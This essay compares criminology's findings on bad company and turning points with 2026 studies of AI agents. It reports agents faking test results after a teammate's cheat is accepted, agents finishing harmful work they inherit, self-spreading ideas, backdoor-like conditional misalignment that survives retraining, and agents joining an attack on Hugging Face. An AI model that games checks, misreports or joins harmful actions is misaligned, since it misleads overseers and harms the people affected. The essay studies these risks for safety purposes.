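In 1999 Dishion, McCord and Poulin described a randomised experiment with 119 high-risk adolescents, some of whom met in groups to learn self-control. Those who attended the groups later smoked more than the others, and their teachers reported more delinquency. Dishion's recordings of boys talking in pairs suggest a reason. Delinquent boys laughed when their friends talked about breaking rules, and the boys who got such laughs were more likely to offend later. While an adult teaches a group self-control, its members may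 be encouraging each other to break rules.

Bringing offenders together does not always cause such harm. A 2005 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Bahr Weiss found little evidence that group treatment generally makes antisocial young people worse. The New York job programme put former prisoners together in small crews and, if anything, reduced their convictions. The crews had cleaning to do under a supervisor, which left less time for stories about past crimes than a summer camp does. Young people in custody, by contrast, spend whole days together, and in Florida they strengthened one another's criminal specialities.

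A circle largely avoids the problem because it has only one offender and four to six volunteers. Mentoring by former offenders carries more risk, since a mentor who relapses may lead the man he mentors to relapse too. A programme can reduce that risk by choosing mentors who have stayed out of trouble for years and by keeping in regular touch with both men.

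## What contact with misbehaving agents does to an AI model

The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT calculates which words should come next. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on huge amounts of text and then on examples of the behaviour they want. Using the model normally doesn't change its weights. To change them, developers have to train the model again, which they often do to correct a model that lies or cheats.

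A model's behaviour also depends on its context, which is everything it reads during one session: instructions, messages, files and its own earlier output. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, edit files or write to other agents. An agent loses its context when a session ends, so many keep notes in memory files and read them at the start of the next session.

An agent that reads that a teammate faked a test result and nobody minded may fake one too. The next day, the same model starts work with the same weights and no trace of the message, unless the agent wrote it down or the developers have since trained the model on the previous day's records. Contact with misbehaving agents can therefore change what an agent does without changing the underlying model, whereas a person who has spent a year among burglars can't forget them overnight.

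### Teammates assigned at random

People choose their friends, so it is hard to tell whether delinquent friends lead someone into delinquency or delinquent people choose each other. Researchers can avoid this problem with AI agents by assigning their teammates. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each agent a programming task with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. A fourth teammate, controlled by the researchers, then said it had cheated, said it had reported the fault, or stayed silent.

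With a silent teammate, 63 percent of the agents cheated. The figure was 66 percent with a cheating teammate and 56 percent with an honest one. These averages hide large differences between the seven models:

| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
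| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cheating teammate influenced DeepSeek agents most. They usually tried an honest solution first and had not yet decided whether to cheat when the teammate's message arrived. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already cheated by then, and none of them read the message. The Claude agents nearly always read it, but never cheated and usually told the user what the teammate had done.

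Some agents also picked up their teammate's excuse that everyone cheats on faulty tests. Among agents that cheated, 14 percent of those that heard the excuse described cheating as normal, compared with 3 percent of those with a silent teammate. Young people in custody likewise came to see crime more favourably after serving time with aggressive peers. But language models readily repeat phrases from their context, so the excuse may not have caused the cheating.

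Seeing a teammate get away with cheating has a much larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on similar tasks with 20,111 agents instructed not to cheat. When the team's records included one cheat that an automatic check had accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the fault in all 84 cases.

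An accepted cheat seems to encourage copying both because it may look like permission and because it shows an agent how to cheat. In another of the experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Permission therefore made a difference, but most agents still copied a cheat they knew had failed the audit.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained agents in ways that led them to cheat, and found that even small ones could induce cheating in stronger commercial models.

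### Taking over another agent's harmful work

An agent often has to finish work that another agent began. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested what happens when that work is harmful. They built 20 simulated workplace scenarios, involving refunds, medical privacy and software releases among other things, and ran each model through three versions of each. The agent got a legitimate task, a direct request to do something harmful, or a record of harmful work in progress with an instruction to continue it. A protected log recorded whether the agent carried out the harmful action.

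| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Harmful work to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that does almost no harm on its own tasks can thus do a great deal when it takes over someone else's. How a model responds to direct harmful requests is also a poor guide to what it will do with work it inherits. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out 16 of the 20 harmful requests, but it did the same harm in 11 of the 20 scenarios when the work was already under way.

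The figures are rough because each model was tested only once on each scenario in each condition. Zero harmful actions in 20 legitimate tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The 5-point difference for Qwen comes from a single scenario and could easily be chance. The 45-point difference for DeepSeek is more convincing, since nine scenarios turned out worse and none better.

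The agents may not have been following a peer, because Wu and colleagues presented the record as the agent's own earlier work. The test therefore resembles continuing one's own burglary more than joining a friend's. The results also depended heavily on whether the record included the final harmful step, ready to carry out. DeepSeek did no harm when the researchers cut the record off after about a quarter, half or three quarters, though it usually stalled or ran out of time instead of doing the safe thing. With the complete record, it did harm in 85 percent of scenarios. The agents seem to have been finishing a step already laid out for them, which is closer to taking an opportunity than to learning a new attitude.

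### Whether the effect outlasts the contact

Criminologists can test whether marriage changed a man by looking at what he does after a divorce. The equivalent test for an agent is to remove its misbehaving peers and give it new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty team record. When it came in the same conversation as the first, 70 percent of the agents whose first record showed an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty.

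In a second version, a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes. The figures were 39 and 32 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the influence was therefore in the conversation, and starting a new one removed it, a remedy people don't have.

Memory files can undo this remedy. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one set-up, two agents exchanged messages, the researchers wiped their contexts, and any agent that had taken up the idea then met a new agent. An idea could survive the wipe only if the agent had saved it in a file. Agents passed the idea on in 55 percent of later meetings if they had saved it in the file that supplies their standing instructions, but in only 17 percent if they had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never brought it up.

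A group can also preserve an influence that none of its agents remember. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. One agent at a time saw the others' current opinions and chose its own, with no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers then added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, waited for the group to shift, and removed the added agents. The group kept its new opinion on one topic, but on another, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

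The difference depends on how strongly agents follow the majority and how strongly they prefer one opinion. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chooses opinion A was close to

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity and h is the preference for A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

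If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 8 percent of the time. That is less than the 10 percent who already support A, so support for A does not recover, even though every agent would prefer A in an evenly divided group. If the preference for A is stronger, with h at 0.5, the agent chooses A 23 percent of the time against the same majority, and the group drifts back to A.

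Wiping one agent's context may therefore do little good if the agent returns to the same group. But the agents in these simulations had only one another's opinions to guide them, and some of the choices were trivial, such as whether to prefer cats or dogs. Agents may be harder to sway when a choice involves real harm.

Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of agents earned points when both chose the same word from two options. Interaction could strengthen a single agent's preference, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. For one pair of words, agents built on Meta's Llama model individually preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Flint and colleagues note that such biases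 are not the same as a conflict with human values, but the result is still a reason not to judge a group by testing one agent alone.

### When misbehaviour spreads

One agent's misbehaviour becomes a larger problem if each agent it affects goes on to affect others. Wu and colleagues borrow a formula from the study of epidemics to describe when this happens. In its simplest form, the number of further agents that each affected agent brings in is

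contacts per hour × share of contacts that adopt the behaviour ÷ recoveries per hour.

Recovery means the agent corrects itself or someone stops it. If the recovery rate is 0.5 an hour, an affected agent keeps misbehaving for two hours on average. The table gives invented cases.

| | Contacts per hour | Share adopting | Recoveries per hour | Further agents affected by each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
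| No precautions | 2 | 40% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Half as many contacts | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Operators stop agents twice as fast | 2 | 40% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agents get a warning | 2 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With no precautions, each affected agent affects 1.6 others on average, so the second wave contains about 2.6 agents and the tenth about 110. If each agent affects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. At an average of 0.8, it reaches about five agents in all, counting the first, and at 0.4 it reaches fewer than two.

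Making spontaneous misbehaviour rarer does not change these figures. If an agent misbehaves unprompted once in 10,000 tasks on average, the chance of at least one case over 20,000 tasks is 86 percent. Halving the rate lowers that chance to 63 percent, but any outbreak that does start will grow as fast as before.

Nobody can yet calculate the real figure for a working system. Wu and colleagues measured how often an agent carried out harmful work given to it directly, but not how often agents would meet, pass such work on or recover. They also did not observe misbehaviour spreading through several agents in turn.

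Papadopoulos and colleagues observed ideas spreading this way and give a similar rule. An idea that passes to a new agent in a quarter of meetings will tend to spread when each affected agent meets more than four others. They found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In a team of six programming agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a devotion to whales but not a belief in AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash took up both.

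Idle agents were more susceptible than busy ones. Work helped mainly because an affected agent focused on its task and forgot to pass the idea on. Keeping busy may not help people in the same way, since it did not reduce arrests in the Midwestern job trial.

The best protection was a brief warning about ideas that promote their own spread, added to an agent's standing instructions. It made agents almost immune, and some of them talked the affected agent out of the idea. The experiment also favoured spread, because the researchers had used an automated search to find messages that worked. The same search failed to produce an idea that spread well on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and had other posts to read.

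### Good company

Honest behaviour can spread too. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the honest teammate reduced cheating by 7 percentage points, while the cheating one increased it by only 3. The comparison slightly favours the honest teammate, because some models were already cheating every time and could not cheat more.

Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, in *Alignment Propagation*, trained one agent to cooperate and put it in a group of untrained agents playing a game that tempts each player to act selfishly. Cooperation rose from 26 to 62 percent, and with five such agents it rose to 96 percent. Without further training, the cooperative agents also played a second game about trading scarce resources. In that game, 91.5 percent of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6 percent among untrained agents.

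Cooperative agents had to make up about 20 percent of a group to shift it toward cooperation when everyone heard the whole discussion, and about 50 percent when agents negotiated in pairs. An operator who wants to surround an agent they don't fully trust with reliable ones may need fewer of them in a shared discussion. But these results come from cooperation games, and the same agents might do less to stop a teammate from cheating on a task it can't otherwise complete.

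A warning from an honest teammate apparently does much less after the system has rewarded cheating. Vaid found that when the records contained one cheat that nobody had accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another of the experiments, once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

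### Agents that were already looking for ways to cheat

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately made contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some of those that joined cited their peers as a reason.

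The agents in this apparent case of bad company had not met at random. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Their peers' example may only have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. Wijk and colleagues support the first part of this account with their finding that the agents that went looking had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

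This is the selection problem again. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are already trying to cheat, and only those 100 find one another. Sixty of them would have broken a serious rule without contact, and contact raises the number to 70. The rate of serious rule-breaking is then 70 percent among the agents that met and perhaps zero among the other 900, but contact accounts for only 10 of those 70 percentage points.

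Selection is a better explanation of which agents met than of what they did afterwards. Looking for a way to cheat on a test is very different from attacking another company, and Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that no agent of similar ability could have managed alone. The agents may therefore have given one another opportunities to misbehave as well as excuses for it. The random experiments also show that other agents can influence what an undecided agent does, but they can't show how much that influence mattered here. Anderson notes that OpenAI was using models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks, which makes the incident a poor guide to ordinary agents.

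### What nobody has tested on corrected models

Nearly all the models that researchers exposed to misbehaving agents were ordinary released models, which are more like young people with no record than former offenders. A corrected model has shown the unwanted behaviour before, and retraining may have left some of it in place. This could matter because, in Florida's juvenile facilities, contact with other offenders drew young people back into crimes they had committed before but not into new ones.

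Research on corrected models has mostly studied them alone. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compares several ways of retraining models that had become broadly misaligned and tests one group of them with eight set questions, each asked 100 times. Such a test can show whether a model answers well by itself, but not how it acts after a teammate cheats and gets away with it.

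Corrections may not always be secure. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed enough to make a misaligned model behave well again, but much of this quick recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. However, they did this through further training, whereas a message from another agent changes only the model's context.

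The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a model that used to cheat but no longer does, and another that never cheated but behaves equally well when working alone, and give both the same random mix of cheating, honest and silent teammates. If the corrected model cheated more than the other when its teammates cheated, its good conduct would depend partly on which agents its operators placed it with. This is plausible, because some retrained models still misbehave when the input resembles the data that first taught them to misbehave, and a cheating teammate's messages might resemble that data.

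## Whether a deployment setting can do the work of social bonds

The operators of an AI model choose its tasks and instructions, which other agents it works with, who checks its work, and whether it keeps notes between sessions. A marriage or a steady job can change much the same things for a person, so a well-chosen deployment might help a corrected model in the way a turning point helps an offender.

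The turning points that Sampson and Laub described bring supervision, routine, new relationships, a break with the past and room for a new identity. The table shows what could replace each of these for a fixed-weight model, meaning one whose weights don't change during use. The entries are inferences from how such models work, because nobody seems to have tested whether a deployment can act as a turning point.

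| Feature | Agent wiped after each session | Agent that keeps memory files |
|---|---|---|
| Break with the past | Loses every old message but keeps its weights | Brings its old notes along |
| Supervision | A monitor can stop it, but it has no record of being caught | Can read that a monitor caught it last time |
| Routine | Gets the same kind of task every day | Also builds up habits in its notes, good or bad |
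| Relationships | Others may remember it, but it doesn't remember them | Can build on past dealings |
| Identity | Starts from the same instructions every time | Also reads a record of what it has done |

### What a fresh start leaves in place

Wiping an agent's context does not change its weights. A corrected model's unwanted behaviour came from those weights, and retraining may not have removed all of it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* on models with "emergent misalignment". These models learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, and then also give harmful or hateful answers on unrelated subjects.

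The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then retrained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. They asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. After the full retraining, it gave almost no bad answers and scored about as well as the original model on a truthfulness test. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, 0.41 percent of the answers were bad, about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers in that format.

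Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour appears only when a prompt resembles the data the model first learned it from. They found the same pattern in two other models and with a second source of good examples. Still, 0.41 percent is a low rate, so the retraining had removed most of the problem. Their much higher figures come from models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, with no later correction. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

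| Training data | Ordinary prompt | Bad answers | Prompt resembling the bad data | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| The same | How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | Eight open questions | Under 0.4% | The same, in code format | 22.3% |
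| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Eight open questions | Near 0% | The same, in code format | 0.41% |

A bored person on a fishing trip is not asking for a recipe, so the mention of fishing brought back bad behaviour in general, not just the habit of poisoning fish.

For a corrected model, the equivalent of the old neighbourhood is input that resembles the bad training data. An operator who knows what that data looked like could keep the model away from similar input, for example by using a model that once wrote insecure code to answer questions about train times. This is harder when the trigger is obscure. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler when they had no instruction, but nearly always did when given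 the one used in training. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

A more realistic case suggests that much more can survive retraining. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After safety training, the models no longer misbehaved in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70 percent of the misbehaviour remained in some tests where they worked as agents.

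The misleadingly quick recovery in *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason for caution about all such results. The researchers also looked for a consistent sign of misalignment in the weights that training had changed, but found none. They used only one model, Qwen2.5-14B, so their results don't overturn the findings on conditional misalignment. But these results do mean that developers can't yet rely on such measurements to confirm that a correction has worked.

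### Supervision and routine

A foreman keeps a man out of trouble partly because the man could lose his job. A monitor can block an agent's action before it happens, even if the agent has nothing to lose. In this respect the monitor works more like a barracks than a foreman, and its benefit will probably end when the operator switches it off.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, built a monitor for office assistants that keep records of past work. Such an assistant may, for example, put one patient's details into a reply to another. The monitor uses what the assistant has retrieved from memory to predict violations before the assistant writes anything. It caught 97 percent of violations at a simulated medical practice and 98 percent at a simulated university office. Judging by the published accuracy scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. An operator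 could tolerate that if the assistant simply answered without the memory after each alarm, but not if a person had to check every one.

Routine work could keep unusual inputs away from a corrected model, much as an early shift keeps a man from going out at midnight. But routine can also make a risky step look normal. Al-Tawaha and colleagues filled programming agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless developer work, then gave the agents 20 tasks that involved files containing passwords. In all seven combinations of model and software platform, agents exposed passwords more often as this memory grew, and none ever pointed out the problem.

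The researchers suggest two reasons: safety instructions become a smaller part of what the agent reads, and passwords start to look like an ordinary part of the job. The platform may matter too, since GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in up to 10 percent of tasks on one and 30 percent on the other. But with only 20 tasks, that gap could be due to chance.

### Something to lose

A social bond restrains a person because he could lose what he has built up. Game theory shows why this restraint requires memory. Suppose two agents play a game in which each earns 2 points in a round when both cooperate and 1 point when both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner earns 3, and the partner earns nothing. After each round there is an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

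Two agents that always cooperate expect 2 × 5 = 10 points each. If one cheats throughout and the partner remembers and never cooperates again, the cheater expects 3 + (4 × 1) = 7 points. If the partner forgets every time, the cheater expects 3 × 5 = 15. Memory turns a 5-point gain from cheating into a 3-point loss. The partner's memory matters most here, so even an agent whose own memory is wiped can have something to lose, provided that its instructions tell it so.

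*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these payoffs in one of its four games. Six models played the games with instructions to earn as many points as possible. On the scale below, 0 percent means everyone cheats and 100 percent means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| One round, no further contact | 7% |
| Same partner, last three rounds visible | 59% |
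| New partner each round, with a record of that partner's conduct | 32% |
| The same, with a fuller record that also covers past partners' conduct | 23% |
| One round, with a mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| One round, with a binding contract | 80% |

A lasting relationship improved the models' behavior much more than a reputation among strangers did. But the chance of another round in these games is always 80 percent, so an agent has as much to lose in the first round as in the fiftieth. The results suggest that models behave better when they have something to lose, but not that this effect builds up over time, as Laub, Nagin and Sampson argued the effect of marriage does.

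The researchers also gave the models something to lose by telling them to maximise their points. A deployed model may have no goal that losing a relationship would hinder. An operator could write one into its instructions, for instance by stating that a client will leave after any breach of confidence, but no one has tested whether this would restrain a corrected model.

Contracts did best, and they don't require memory. If a player who cheats must give the other player 2 points, cheating a cooperative partner leaves it with only 1 point, less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. For an agent whose memory is wiped, an enforceable penalty of this kind may be a better substitute for a social bond than an attempt to build a relationship.

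### How much an agent should remember

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested the effect of memory by varying how many past rounds seven models could read in games of up to 500 rounds. In a game about trusting a partner with an investment, the models cooperated between 0.2 and 14.5 percent of the time when they could read no past rounds, and between 28.7 and 98 percent when they could read two.

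Cooperation declined in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game as the models were shown more past rounds. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51 percent of trust game rounds when it could read two past rounds, but in fewer than 10 percent when it could read 80. An old betrayal stays in view and prompts retaliation, which adds another betrayal to the record. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered more than its length.

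When they had to answer without first reasoning step by step, all seven models mostly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even with no record of earlier rounds. Their cooperation came from a disposition already in the weights, which is also what developers hope to create when they correct a model. A bond matters more when that disposition is weak or unreliable.

Memory can also do harm when nobody has cheated. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built up their office assistants' memories from thousands of harmless interactions. At intervals, they gave the same 40 requests to each assistant and to an identical model without memory, and counted only the violations that memory had caused. The rate of these violations rose to between 30 and 50 percent as memory accumulated in designs that searched widely through old records, but stayed at around 10 to 20 percent in a design that mostly recalled recent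 events. The researchers had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so everyday rates would be lower.

They needed an identical model without memory for comparison because a simple count of violations over time would have misled them. On a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations kept adding up even for the agent without memory, since the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company's troubles grew. A researcher who compares men's arrests before and after marriage needs a comparison group of single men for the same reason.

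An agent's memory can preserve bad influences as well as good ones. In the experiments with infectious ideas, agents saved the ideas in their files. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that an agent may later treat something it stored in passing as established knowledge. It recommends separate controls for writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories.

Wiping an agent's memory gives it the cleanest break but prevents it from building a bond, while keeping all of it lets the agent carry old problems into new work. A short record of recent dealings, which someone checks before the agent reads it, may be the best compromise. This is an inference from separate experiments on ordinary models. The operator should also keep the full record elsewhere, because a history with the misconduct removed would mislead anyone who used it to judge the agent.

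### Reminding a model what it is like

An operator can give a model an identity by describing one in its instructions. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, an IBM study by Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), tested whether such descriptions keep their effect when a model interacts with badly behaved ones. Four models played more than 3,500 games in groups of three, with five rounds per game and a chance to talk before each decision. They answered yes-or-no questions about their traits before and after playing.

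In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions to compete. In others, one player had instructions to value cooperation and another to win by any means, including lying. The table shows how the neutral player's answers changed, averaged over four antisocial traits: believing that the end justifies the means, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate people.

| Model | All players neutral | With a malicious player | Same, instructions repeated | Same, with trait reminders as well |
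|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +11 points | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

A malicious player made a large difference to Llama and a smaller one to DeepSeek. Qwen became less antisocial in both kinds of game, and gpt-oss-120b barely changed. Repeating the instructions before every turn made three of the models clearly worse. This may be because the instructions began by telling the model it was a competitive game player, so each repetition was a reminder to compete.

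The trait reminders worked better. Before the games, Chang and colleagues identified the traits for which a model agreed with more than 85 percent of the statements. They then added matching statements, such as one about treating people with kindness, to the repeated instructions. This resembles the redemption scripts of former prisoners in Liverpool, who said that the "real me" had been good all along.

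But the researchers took the reminders from the same statements they used to measure the traits. A model that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably agree that kindness matters, even if it would cheat when given the chance. The method also reinforces whatever traits a model already has, which could include a strong tendency to manipulate if retraining had left one in place.

Describing a corrected model favourably can still lead it to behave badly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction that called it a malicious, evil assistant, a technique meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other situations. The trained model later gave bad answers when its instructions called it a direct, honest assistant. GPT-4.1 had not done so before this training, so the new description probably triggered the bad answers because it resembled the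 old one.

### Where models differ from people

People who want to stop offending can look for a job, leave town or avoid certain friends. A model does not normally choose its setting, so the operator has to look for a suitable one. A change of outlook therefore cannot help the model in the way hope seemed to help the British prisoners.

This removes one kind of selection but can introduce another. Suppose a company lets its more reliable model work alone and closely watches the less reliable one. Its records may show more misconduct under supervision, even if supervision reduces it. Kirk could not send the same man both home to New Orleans and away to Texas, but a company can avoid this problem by running the same model in both settings. If exact copies do the same 1,000 tasks with and without a monitor, no hidden difference between the copies can explain the result.

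Copying a corrected model also multiplies the effect of any flaw. If a million users each sent it one prompt with a 0.41 percent chance of a bad answer, about 4,100 of them would get one. These failures would not be independent, because every copy has the same triggers.

Offending falls in nearly every group of people as they get older, and a former offender who avoids arrest for long enough eventually poses no more risk than anyone else. A model with fixed weights doesn't mature in this way. If it completes 10,000 customer-service tasks without misconduct, its true rate of misconduct in that work is probably below 0.03 percent, but that is little evidence of how it would behave as a programmer. If it keeps memory files, its behaviour may even get worse with time, as the office assistants' did.

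### Choosing and testing a setting

Developers should test a corrected model on prompts that resemble the data behind its old behaviour, including superficial features such as layout. If the model gives bad answers to 0.41 percent of such prompts, a test needs about 730 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad answer. If only 40 of the 800 prompts in a test use the code format, there is an 85 percent chance that none of those 40 will produce a bad answer.

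They should also test it in the settings where it will work, with as much memory as it will have built up by then. Suppose a developer runs the same corrected model through 1,000 tasks in each of four conditions and counts the cases of misconduct:

| | Wiped after each session | Three months of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2 | 9 |
| Programming | 15 | 60 |

A good setting can control the behaviour of a wiped agent with fixed weights, but cannot reform it. Moving the wiped agent from programming to customer service cuts misconduct from about 15 tasks in 1,000 to 2. If the operator moves it back a year later, it will again misbehave in about 15, because it has kept nothing from that year. A husband, by contrast, may keep some of his good habits after a divorce.

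An agent with memory files might carry good habits from one job to the next in its notes. To test this, the developer could give one copy of the agent its notes from a year in customer service, give another copy no notes, and assign both to programming. If the copy with the notes behaves better, the year in customer service has had an effect that outlasts the setting. But anyone who deletes or changes the notes could undo that effect, so the operator should repeat the test whenever the memory, the instructions or the kind of work changes.
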